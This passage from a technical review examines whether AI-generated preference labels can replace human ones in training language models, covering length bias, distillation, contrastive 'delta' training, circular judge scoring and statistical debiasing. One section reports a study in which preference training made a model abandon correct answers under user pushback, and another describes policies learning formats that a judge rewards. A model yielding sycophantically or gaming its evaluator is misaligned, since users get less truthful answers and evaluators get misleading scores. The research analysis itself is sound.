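| Helpful dialogue: model labels against baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human labels against baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: model labels against human labels | 52% | 50% |

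For summaries, the length correction removes more than half of each policy's margin above a 50 percent win rate, but it barely changes how the policies trained on model labels compare with those trained on human labels. The gap in harmless rates widens slightly, to 91 percent for model labels and 78 percent for human labels. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it depends on the regression having captured how length affects people's choices. A longer summary may also win because it includes more of the post.

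On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement over the baseline after the length correction. Two policies can therefore get similar scores because neither has learned much.

### Smaller judges

The judge in the main experiment was much larger than the policy. Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a judge the same size as the policy. The smaller judge's labels matched people's choices less often than the large judge's, by about 15 percentage points, but the policy trained with it still beat the baseline 68 percent of the time. For summaries of equal length, the estimated win rate was 59 percent, the same as with the large judge.

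Training worked better when the small judge scored each response directly, without a reward model. The resulting policy beat the baseline 74 percent of the time on summaries, or 65 percent at equal length, and 66 percent of the time on helpful dialogue. For dialogue, the judge was the same model that training started from, so the policy improved without a larger model or human comparisons of the responses.

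How often labels matched human choices poorly predicted the policies' win rates. The large and small judges differed by 15 points in agreement with human choices, but the policies trained on their labels differed by only 3 points in win rate against the baseline. Lee and colleagues also tested the large judge with two prompts. The better prompt's labels matched human choices only 2 points more often, but the resulting policy's win rate was 4 points higher (67 percent compared with 63), and people preferred that policy in 59 percent of direct comparisons. Each of these tests compares only two policies, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

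### What equal win rates establish

Equal win rates show that the raters found two policies about equally good on the prompts they saw. This is useful to a developer who wants summaries that people similar to the raters will like, because model labels cost much less than human labels. Equal win rates do not show that the individual labels agree or that the human and model objectives are the same.

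Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, all equally likely at first. People's rewards for them are 2, 1 and 0, while the judge's are 2, 0 and 1. Both rank A highest, but 73 percent of people prefer B to C, while the judge prefers C to B 73 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training on either set of labels produces a policy that gives A 87 percent of the time. If people then compare the two policies, the one trained on human labels wins about 52 percent of the time. An evaluation with 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it could easily miss the difference.

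Now suppose the developers use the policies on similar prompts where the model cannot produce an answer as good as A. One policy mostly gives B and the other mostly gives C, and the policy trained on human labels wins 68 percent of the time. The objectives already differed, but the difference hardly showed on the original prompts.

Policies can also tie because they have different faults. Lee and colleagues read some of the summaries and noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, while the policy trained on model labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or repeated stock phrases. If half the raters cared most about accuracy and the other half about fluency, such policies could each win half the time. The evidence doesn't establish that these two policies differ in this way, however, because blind ratings of 70 summaries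 for accuracy, coverage and coherence showed no significant difference.

The result may also depend on who evaluates the policies. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, human labels improved the policy about twice as much as GPT-4's labels did, but the same pool of crowdworkers labelled the training data and judged the results. Lee and colleagues took their human labels from existing datasets, so their labellers and evaluators were probably different people. Human labels may have a smaller advantage when the evaluators do not share the labellers' tastes. The tasks and models also differed, so this is only one possible reason the two studies disagree.

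### Preferred more often, satisfactory less often

A win rate shows which response people prefer, but not whether either response is good enough. *HRLAIF* measured both. The study trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on GPT-3.5's labels, and about 20 annotators compared its answers to 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories with the original model's answers. They also marked each answer as satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and helpful.

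| Model | Satisfactory answers | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 labels, early | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-3.5 labels, middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3.5 labels, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 with answer keys, middle | 65.0% | 56.9% |

By the middle of training on GPT-3.5's labels, people preferred the new answers but found fewer of them satisfactory. The share fell from 62.9 to 58.3 percent, a difference of only 11 answers out of 240, which could partly be chance. But the average score on automatic tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, while with answer keys it stayed at 47.3.

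In Li and colleagues' examples, training made the answers more detailed, which improved one answer and worsened another. When asked for the cost of a 25-dollar haircut with a 15 percent tip, both the original and trained models gave the right total, but the trained model also explained the calculation correctly, and its answer won the comparison. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, the original model gave only that line, while the trained model added many more lines and an inaccurate description of the poem, which made its answer unsatisfactory.

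More accurate labels mainly kept training from making the policy's answers worse. GPT-3.5 labelled mathematics much more accurately when given answer keys, but annotators were satisfied with 5 of 20 mathematics answers both before and after training, with or without the keys. On multiple-choice questions, satisfactory answers rose from 12 to 15 out of 20 with the keys and fell to 11 without them.

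The experiment had no policy trained on human labels. People also tend to favour detailed answers, so human labels might have caused some of the same decline. GPT-3.5 is also much weaker than recent judges.

### Prompted judges and trained reward models

Most of the judges above were not trained on the preference data they labelled. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such training in *Generative Reward Models*. They compared Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to reason before choosing, with reward models built from the same model and trained on preference labels.

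They report that, on data like the training data, the trained models matched between 9 and 36 percent more labels, in relative terms, than the prompted judge. On UltraFeedback, the trained models matched about 74 percent of the labels and the prompted judge matched 68 percent. On UltraInteract, a collection of problems in mathematics, code and logic, the trained models matched about 94 percent and the prompted judge 69 percent.

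GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind UltraFeedback's preference labels, so the trained models were trained to predict GPT-4's preferences, and the prompted judge was not. The result shows the benefit of learning a particular labeller's preferences, whether that labeller is a person or a model. It does not show that prompted judges are worse at predicting people's preferences.

That benefit did not always carry over to new data. After training on UltraInteract, the standard reward model did worse than guessing on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a separate test, while the prompted judge scored 77 percent. Mahan and colleagues got the best result by having the judge write several explanations for each pair, then using DPO to train it to favor those that led to the dataset's label over the rest. The trained judge scored 90 percent on UltraInteract and 87 percent on RewardBench's reasoning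 questions.

In one example, a user asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. The prompted judge chose an answer that listed three because it was more detailed, while the trained judge chose the answer that listed two. Mahan and colleagues tested the labels but did not train policies on them, and experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that more accurate labels do not necessarily produce a better policy.

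### When experts disagree too

Ordinary raters can usually tell whether a summary is good, but judging a research plan is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and tested whether they could tell which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Other researchers matched them an estimated 77 percent of the time.

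To build the test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals separately, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

At first, the researchers agreed with one another about which proposal was better only 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards. But when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, researchers who had not taken part in it agreed 68 percent of the time. The final test uses only such confident judgements, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points, so it covers the clearest cases. Across all the proposals, even a very good judge could not have agreed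 with the researchers much more often than chance.

With 92 pairs, a score from guessing has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. The other models, which scored as low as 41 percent, were not distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it could reason for longer. No other model improved with more reasoning in both of the formats Baig and colleagues tried.

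Some errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A policy trained on such labels could learn to echo the question instead of proposing better research.

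A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the commenter noted that Fable 5 wrote little and apparently could not search the web. More time might change both sets of labels.

Baig and colleagues used agreement with experts because nobody knew which proposals would have led to better research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a related skill by its results. Models planned experiments for eight problems in AI research and interpreted the outcomes, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, but the estimated advantage of 2.3 times has a wide 95 percent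 confidence interval (1.15 to 4.37).

Designing experiments for a fixed problem differs from choosing between proposals, and TASTE did not include Opus 5.5. Still, a model that disagrees with experts about research may sometimes be right. TASTE counts every such disagreement as the model's error, but an experiment can show that the experts were wrong.

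## What explains the gains from model labels

A policy's improvement after training on a judge's labels is evidence that the labels match human preferences only if labels that don't match them would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose valid labels would improve a policy 90 percent of the time, and labels that only separate strong writers from weak ones would do so 80 percent of the time. A developer who considers the two kinds equally likely and then sees an improvement should raise the chance that the labels are valid from 50 percent to only 53 percent.

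The fine-tuned model may improve because it learns a stronger model's abilities, or because training needs only pairs in which one response is somewhat better than the other. If the model that wrote the labels also scores the responses, the fine-tuned model may only appear to improve.

### Distillation from a stronger model

Lambert distinguishes two meanings of distillation. In the technical sense, a small model learns to match a larger model's probabilities for every next token. In everyday use, distillation means any training of a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. A preference label is a very small output, but if a strong judge consistently picks the answer that shows more capability, the model trained on its labels can acquire some of that capability. The resulting gain is real, but it reflects the judge's ability and may have little to do with what people prefer.

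If distillation explains the gain, imitating the strong model's answers should work at least as well as learning from its choices. Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) by separating three roles. A teacher writes example answers, a critic chooses between two answers, and an evaluator compares the fine-tuned models' answers to new prompts. The training prompts came from about 46,000 single-turn exchanges in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared.

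To train on feedback, Sharma and colleagues first had a base model imitate the teacher's answers to 10 percent of the prompts. They stopped at 10 percent because more examples brought little improvement. For each remaining prompt, they paired an answer from the teacher with one from the policy, asked the critic which was better, and trained the policy with DPO. They included a teacher's answer in each pair, where developers usually take both from the policy, because it gave better results and they wanted to test feedback at its most effective. For comparison, they trained a model to imitate a teacher's answers to all the prompts, without preference labels.

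When GPT-3.5 wrote the example answers, training on feedback from GPT-4 raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 points for some base models. But training on GPT-4's answers alone, with no feedback, did as well or better for every base model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The researchers attribute nearly all of the apparent benefit of feedback to the practice, common at the time, of taking example answers from GPT-3.5 and labels from the stronger GPT-4.

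The benefit also depended on the model being trained. Llama 7B won 45 percent of its comparisons after training on labels on its own responses, and 48 percent after training on labels on Mistral 7B's responses. Mistral 7B won 69 percent with the labels on Llama's responses and 71 percent with the labels on its own. Each set of labels led to win rates more than 20 points apart, so a model's win rate is a poor measure of the quality of the labels it was trained on.

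### Why imitation can beat perfect labels

Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simulated bandit with 100 possible actions, each with a known reward. The teacher's actions centre on the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. Another starts from the student and learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, with $\beta$ at 0.1. This second policy earns more than the student but much less than the first.

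The labels came from the true reward, so a biased judge cannot be the cause. The student rarely tried any good actions, and preference training can raise a response's probability only in proportion to how often the policy already gives it. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts, and that answer's reward is 1 higher than any other's. At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies its odds by about 22,000, but this raises its probability to only 2 percent. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would raise it above 99 percent, but only if the reward model correctly scores a kind of answer it has almost never seen.

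Imitating the teacher's answers can therefore work better than preference training even when the labels are valid. Preference training could work better if some of the student's answers are already better than the teacher's, because it can make those answers more likely, while imitation trains the student to copy the full range of the teacher's answers.

The simulation does not explain all the experiments. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, every pair contained a GPT-4 answer, so the data included good answers. GPT-4 probably preferred its own answer to the small model's in most of those pairs. If so, its labels contained little information beyond which model had written each answer.

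Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that imitation would also suffice when people supply the data. Ouyang and colleagues, among others, found that training on human preference labels gave clearly better results than imitating human answers. Contractors may lack the knowledge or incentive to write a good answer but still recognise one. Language models don't have this limitation, and comparing two answers can take them more computation than writing one, because they have to read both.

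Distillation from a stronger model also cannot explain every gain from model labels. In one test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the policy improved even though its judge was the same model that training had started from.

### Contrast between better and worse responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference training depends mainly on the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta. The policy can improve even when both responses are worse than what it already writes, because it learns how the better response differs from the other and can go further in that direction than either.

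A small experiment on formatting shows the effect. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two raised the average to 81, and the model made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the original average almost unchanged.

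Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open training recipe. Its developers had collected responses from many strong models and used GPT-4o to score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but replaced the responses with ones from two small models in the same family. They always labeled the larger model's response as preferred, without having a judge compare the two.

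| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the preferred responses in the best of these datasets, scored only 57.5 itself. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 45.8, far below the policy that improved when trained to prefer its responses.

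The comparison with GPT-4o's labels on the same responses matters most for validity. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5 percent of pairs, so using its labels instead changed about a fifth of them, yet the average score hardly moved. If GPT-4o's labels were more valid on those pairs, the benchmarks did not show it. This may also help explain why policies trained on human and model labels tied in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, although one reward model predicted people's choices better than the other. The human and model labels could have agreed where one response was clearly better and differed on pairs that hardly affected the result.

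The labels still have to favor the better response on average. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model, its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, it fell from 63.9 to 63.2. Both changes are small but in the expected direction.

The gains grew as the contrast within pairs increased, but levelled off once the average difference reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's 1-to-5 rating scale. The policy got worse when it was trained to prefer responses from a 72-billion-parameter model over those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. The researchers suspect that both responses in those pairs were much better than the policy's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

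### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a direction in space and classifies each point by which side of a boundary it falls on. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a model's direction and the correct one. A model with $\alpha = 1$ is always right, and one with $\alpha = 0$ is right half the time.

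Take a student with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$, which is right about 80 percent of the time, a better teacher with $\alpha_c = 0.5$ (67 percent) and a worse teacher with $\alpha_r = 0.2$ (56 percent). Imitating either teacher would probably harm the student. Preference training instead moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The difference between the teachers' directions has a component of $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ along the correct direction, so on average the movement helps. The student improves if

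$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. In this example $N$ must be below 0.135. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so $N$ is usually close to zero. Training must also stop in time, before the student picks up the teachers' errors.

Real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may be more correlated than in the theorem's typical case. The proof also requires the better teacher to be better by the standard that matters. If the larger model is more accurate but people would prefer the smaller one's plainer style, training on the contrast between them will make the policy more accurate, but people will like it less.

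### Contrast in the Olmo 3 models

The Allen Institute for AI used this method for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the preference pairs for the reasoning version combined preferred responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks before preference training. Training it to imitate the preferred responses lowered the average to 64.5, but preference training on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9, so simple copying cannot explain the gain. However, Qwen3 32B scored 83.2, so unlike the small models in the Tülu experiment, it had abilities the 7-billion-parameter model lacked and could have passed some of them on.

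The developers also wanted labels from a judge for the version that answers without long reasoning. They replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 and updated the pool of models that wrote responses, but the resulting policy was no better, and sometimes worse, than one trained on their older dataset. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, leaving little contrast between them. To increase the contrast, they included responses from weaker models in each set and used the worst response as the rejected one. They describe these changes as critical.

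### What else the policy learns from the contrast

When one model writes all the preferred responses, the policy can learn any habit that distinguishes that model from the other. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how visible such habits are. If the preferred model shows a feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, a rule that looks only at that feature identifies the preferred response with accuracy

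$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 percent, a rule that picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, correctly picks the larger model's answer 75 percent of the time without assessing quality. More data from the same two models does not change this.

In their experiments, Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82 percent of pairs. For mathematics answers from two other pairs of models, a classifier that used only formatting ranked a random preferred response above a random rejected one 83 percent of the time for one pair and 100 percent for the other. Policies trained on two-model data learned to distinguish preferred from rejected responses much more accurately than policies trained on judged responses from many models, but they improved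 less on benchmarks. One small Olmo model gained 4.8 points from the judged data and lost 0.1 on average from the two-model data.

This conflicts with the Tülu result, where the two kinds of data did equally well. The studies used different policies and mostly different generators, so the method's success may depend on those choices. The judged data also used responses from many models, so the judge was not the only difference. Curci and colleagues partly separated these two factors by drawing responses from nine models and ranking the models by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. Three of four policies improved more than with two-model data, but all four remained well below the results with judged data. The judge may therefore have contributed something that contrast and variety did not.

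The contrast between paired responses can also transfer a trait that no labeller would have chosen. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and then told them that their correct answers were wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandoned its correct answers 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent afterwards. Most of the increase came from the pairs written by Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35 percent, and training with their labels reversed produced a rate of 0.6 percent.

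The researchers found no examples in the data of a model giving in to a user. However, Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates predicted the trained policy's rate well. The labels could thus raise a benchmark average while making the policy less likely to defend a correct answer.

Some gains do not require labels that favour the correct answer. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had one model solve 3,500 mathematics problems and built four preference datasets from its solutions, including one that always ranked a wrong solution above a right one. Training on any of the four raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter policy, from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0 percent. The usual labels, which rank right solutions above wrong ones, produced the largest gain. They infer that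 much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. That is plausible, but nothing in the design made the wrong solutions better reasoned than the right ones, so part of the gain may come from preference training itself. Training on randomly assigned labels would help test this.

### A labeller with 125 million parameters

If contrast is enough, a very weak labeller should work, provided it can recognise clear differences. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested one with 125 million parameters. They trained it on part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons, and had it relabel the rest. They then trained policies with up to 13 billion parameters on either its labels or the original human ones.

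A separate reward model, used in place of human judges, scored the policies trained on the weak model's labels about as high as those trained on human labels, or higher. In some tests the weak labeller also outperformed GPT-4, which was only prompted. The gains are unlikely to come from distilling a more capable model, since the labeller was a hundredth the size of the largest policy. But the labeller had been trained on human labels for the same task and GPT-4 had not, so the result suggests that task-specific training mattered more than size, not that any weak model can judge well.

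The weak model's labels matched the human labels only 60.6 percent of the time, but its mistakes were mostly on pairs of similar quality. When the labels matched, the stand-in reward model scored the preferred response 2.27 points higher on average. When they differed, the reward model scored the weak model's choice only 0.36 points lower on average, and in 44 percent of these cases it scored that choice higher.

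Tao and Li also trained a policy only on pairs where the weak labeller contradicted people. Its score still rose by 1.79 points, compared with 2.61 for all the pairs. This is only weak evidence that the labels in DPO hardly matter, because the researchers measured the rise from the raw pretrained model, and every policy had first imitated the responses its labeller preferred. On the contradictory pairs, those responses averaged 5.17 and the rejected ones 5.53, while the pretrained model scored about 2.2, so imitating either set could have produced a large gain.

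### When the judge also does the scoring

Circular scoring occurs when the same model, the judge, labels the training data and evaluates the policy. Suppose people find the old and new policies' answers equally good, but training has taught the new policy to use a format that earns a bonus of 1 in log-odds from the judge. The judge will prefer the new answers 73 percent of the time, while people will prefer them 50 percent of the time. If the judge is the only evaluator, developers will report a large improvement.

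Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model, with the same prompt, as critic and evaluator, to keep the two sets of preferences aligned. This should have favoured the policies trained on the critic's labels, so it is more surprising that imitation still matched or beat them. But imitation had an advantage too, because a policy that copies GPT-4's answers also learns its style. The experiments on preference leakage found that judges favoured models that had imitated their answers more than models that had learned from their labels. Sharma and colleagues also ran a second set of experiments with Claude in place of GPT-4, again as teacher, critic and evaluator. The study had no human evaluators, so it cannot establish which policy people would prefer.

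Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid this problem, but few evaluations use only such benchmarks. In the Tülu experiment, the best small-model pairs raised the average by 6.2 points. The score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses, rose from 12.2 to 36.1, which accounts for 2.2 of the 6.2 points. The rest came mostly from tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and following instructions. Those gains are not circular, but the tests measure ability, which is only part of what people want from a response.

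### Controls that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one part of the experiment.

| Control | What it tests | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the strong model's or the preferred responses | Whether copying explains the gain | Sharma and colleagues; Geng and colleagues; *Olmo 3*; Blank and colleagues |
| Use a judge no stronger than the policy | Whether the gain requires a stronger model | *RLAIF vs. RLHF*; Tao and Li |
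| Reverse the labels | Whether their direction matters | Geng and colleagues; Blank and colleagues |
| Label the same responses by a crude rule | Whether the judge's individual verdicts add anything | Geng and colleagues |
| Label the same responses with human choices | Whether the judge does as well as people | *RLAIF vs. RLHF*; Tao and Li |
| Have people evaluate the policies | Whether the gain exists only by a model's standard | *RLAIF vs. RLHF*; *AlpacaFarm*; *HRLAIF* |

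*RLAIF vs. RLHF* comes closest to ruling out the rival explanations, because neither distillation nor circular scoring can explain all of its gains. But it did not include a policy trained on labels from a crude rule, such as always preferring the longer summary. Such a policy might have done nearly as well, given how much length contributed to the gains on summaries.

A stricter test would use only the pairs on which the judge and a large panel of people disagree, because clear differences in quality can make the two sets of labels agree and so produce a tie. Two policies would start from the same model, without first imitating either set of preferred responses. One would learn from the judge's labels and the other from the panel's, and new evaluators who had labelled none of the data would compare them. If the evaluators preferred the policy trained on the panel's labels, the judge would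 have missed something people care about, however much its labels improved the policy on other pairs. If they preferred the other policy, that would suggest the judge had avoided mistakes the panel made.

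## Correcting model labels with a small number of human labels

Labelling more pairs doesn't reduce a judge's bias, but developers can measure the bias on a small set of pairs that people have also labelled, and then subtract it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that survey statisticians have corrected estimates this way since the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers call the modern version prediction-powered inference.

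### A worked example

Suppose developers want to know how often people prefer a new policy's responses to the old policy's. A judge compares 10,000 pairs and prefers the new policy's response in 62 percent of them. The developers then draw 500 other pairs at random from the same source and have both the judge and people compare them. On these, the judge prefers the new policy's response 61 percent of the time and people prefer it 54 percent. The judge seems to overrate the new policy by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55 percent.

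This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, but a poor judge makes it less precise. Let $s_J$ be 1 when the judge prefers the new policy's response and 0 otherwise, and let $s_H$ be the same for people. With $N$ pairs that only the judge labels and $n$ pairs that both label, the variance of the estimate, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, also set out, is

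$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_J)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_J - s_H)}{n}$$

The first term is tiny when $N$ is 10,000. The second depends on how often the judge and people disagree in either direction, not only on the net difference of 7 points. Suppose they disagree on 25 percent of the 500 pairs, with the judge alone preferring the new policy on 80 pairs and people alone preferring it on 45. The standard error is then about 2.3 points. The 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 54 percent with a standard error of 2.2 points, so adding the judge's labels does not make the estimate more precise.

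If the judge and people disagree on only 10 percent of pairs, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. Reaching the same standard error with human labels alone would take about 1,160 labels.

Developers can also take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only one, giving the corrected estimate more weight when the judge agrees with people more often. With the best weights, using the judge's labels never increases the variance. When the judge disagrees with people 25 percent of the time, the corrected estimate gets a weight of 0.48, and the standard error is 2.0 points.

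Even with the best weights and unlimited judge labels, the effective number of human labels increases by a factor of at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can exceed this limit when the scores are yes-or-no and the human-labelled pairs are a random sample. The table shows the limit for two evenly matched policies and a judge with no net bias.

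| Agreement between judge and people | Correlation | Human labels that 500 are worth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 549 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 667 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 980 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2,632 |

GPT-4 agreed with the majority of crowdworkers 65 percent of the time in the AlpacaFarm study. The 2026 judges in Norman and colleagues' tests reached 79 to 85 percent on MT-Bench, excluding ties.

### The factor-of-two limit

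Evaluation is hardest when the new model may be better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The judge can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. In a favourable case, the judge spots all 10 of the model's mistakes. Its own 10 errors are then all correct answers marked as wrong, so only half of the 20 answers it marks as wrong really are. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 500 human labels are worth at most 900.

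A judge that makes half as many errors as the model raises the limit from two to four. A judge can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge.

The researchers compared the theorem with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench. On MMLU the ceiling was usually well below two, and it exceeded two only when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged MT-Bench, the ceiling came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

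The theorem is better suited to tests of accuracy than to win rates. If people prefer a policy 54 percent of the time, the theorem applies only when the judge agrees with people at most 54 percent of the time. A judge with 90 percent agreement can therefore save more than half the labels when comparing two similar policies, as in the worked example. For preferences, the correlation between model and human labels is a better guide to the savings than the factor of two.

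Developers also have to repeat the correction for each policy, because the judge's bias can differ between them. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Policies A and B get the same 80 right, plus 5 more for A and 15 more for B. If the developers use the judge's answers as the key, A scores 95 and B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. B scores lower because it correctly answers more of the questions the judge got wrong. Subtracting A's 10-point bias from B's score would lower it to 75, even further from its true score.

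### Debiased DPO

A preference-training loss is also an average over labelled pairs, so the same correction can apply to it. Xia and colleagues do this in debiased direct preference optimisation (DB-DPO). For each pair, let $\ell_J$ be the ordinary DPO loss with the judge's label and $\ell_H$ the loss with a human label. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge only}} \ell_J \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} w\,\ell_J \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} w\,\ell_H$$

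1. The first term is what developers would minimise if they trusted the judge. It covers the large set of pairs that only the judge has labelled.
2. The second term subtracts the loss that the judge's labels produce on the pairs that people have also labelled.
3. The third term adds the loss that the human labels produce on those same pairs.

The weights $w$ allow for differences between the two sets of responses. If both sets come from the same model, every weight is 1.

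Suppose the percentages in the worked example described how often the longer of two answers is preferred. The judge would then prefer the longer answer in 62 percent of pairs in the large set and 61 percent in the small set, where people would prefer it in 54 percent. Ordinary DPO on the judge's labels would fit a 62 percent preference for the longer answer, while the corrected loss is lowest at 62 − 61 + 54 = 55 percent. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and both answers are equally likely before training, the trained policy would give the longer answer 88 percent of the time with the corrected loss, compared with 99 percent with ordinary DPO.

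When the judge and the person agree on a pair, the second and third terms cancel. When they disagree, the two terms sum to $-w/n$ times the difference in implicit reward between the person's choice and the judge's, so training increases that difference. Unlike in ordinary DPO, this pressure does not fade once the policy ranks the pair correctly, so a policy able to memorise the human-labelled pairs could keep lowering the loss on them without learning anything general. The theory rules this out with the assumption that rewards stay within a fixed range.

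The weights matter when developers reuse an old human dataset, since another model probably wrote its responses. The weight for a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_J(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_H(y_1 \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_J(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_H(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_J$ is the model that wrote the responses for the judge and $\pi_H$ the one that wrote those for people. Suppose the responses differ only in whether they use bullet points, which $\pi_J$ uses 60 percent of the time and $\pi_H$ 20 percent. A pair in which both responses have bullet points gets a weight of 9, and a pair in which neither does gets 0.25. This makes the small set resemble the large one on average, but a few pairs now dominate it. By the usual approximation, 500 human labels weighted this way are only as informative as 125 unweighted ones. Developers often don't know the probabilities either, and Xia and colleagues estimate the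 weights by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart.

They also bound how far the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best achievable. One part of the bound shrinks as the judge labels more pairs. A second part depends on the rate at which the judge and people disagree, divided by the number of human labels, so cutting disagreement from 25 to 10 percent reduces this part as much as collecting 2.5 times as many human labels. A third part comes from errors in the weights and also shrinks as disagreement falls.

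### A version that assumes no reward

DB-DPO assumes that a Bradley-Terry reward explains people's choices. Xia and colleagues offer a second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), for when that assumption fails. It maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference policy's, minus the usual KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{P}(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

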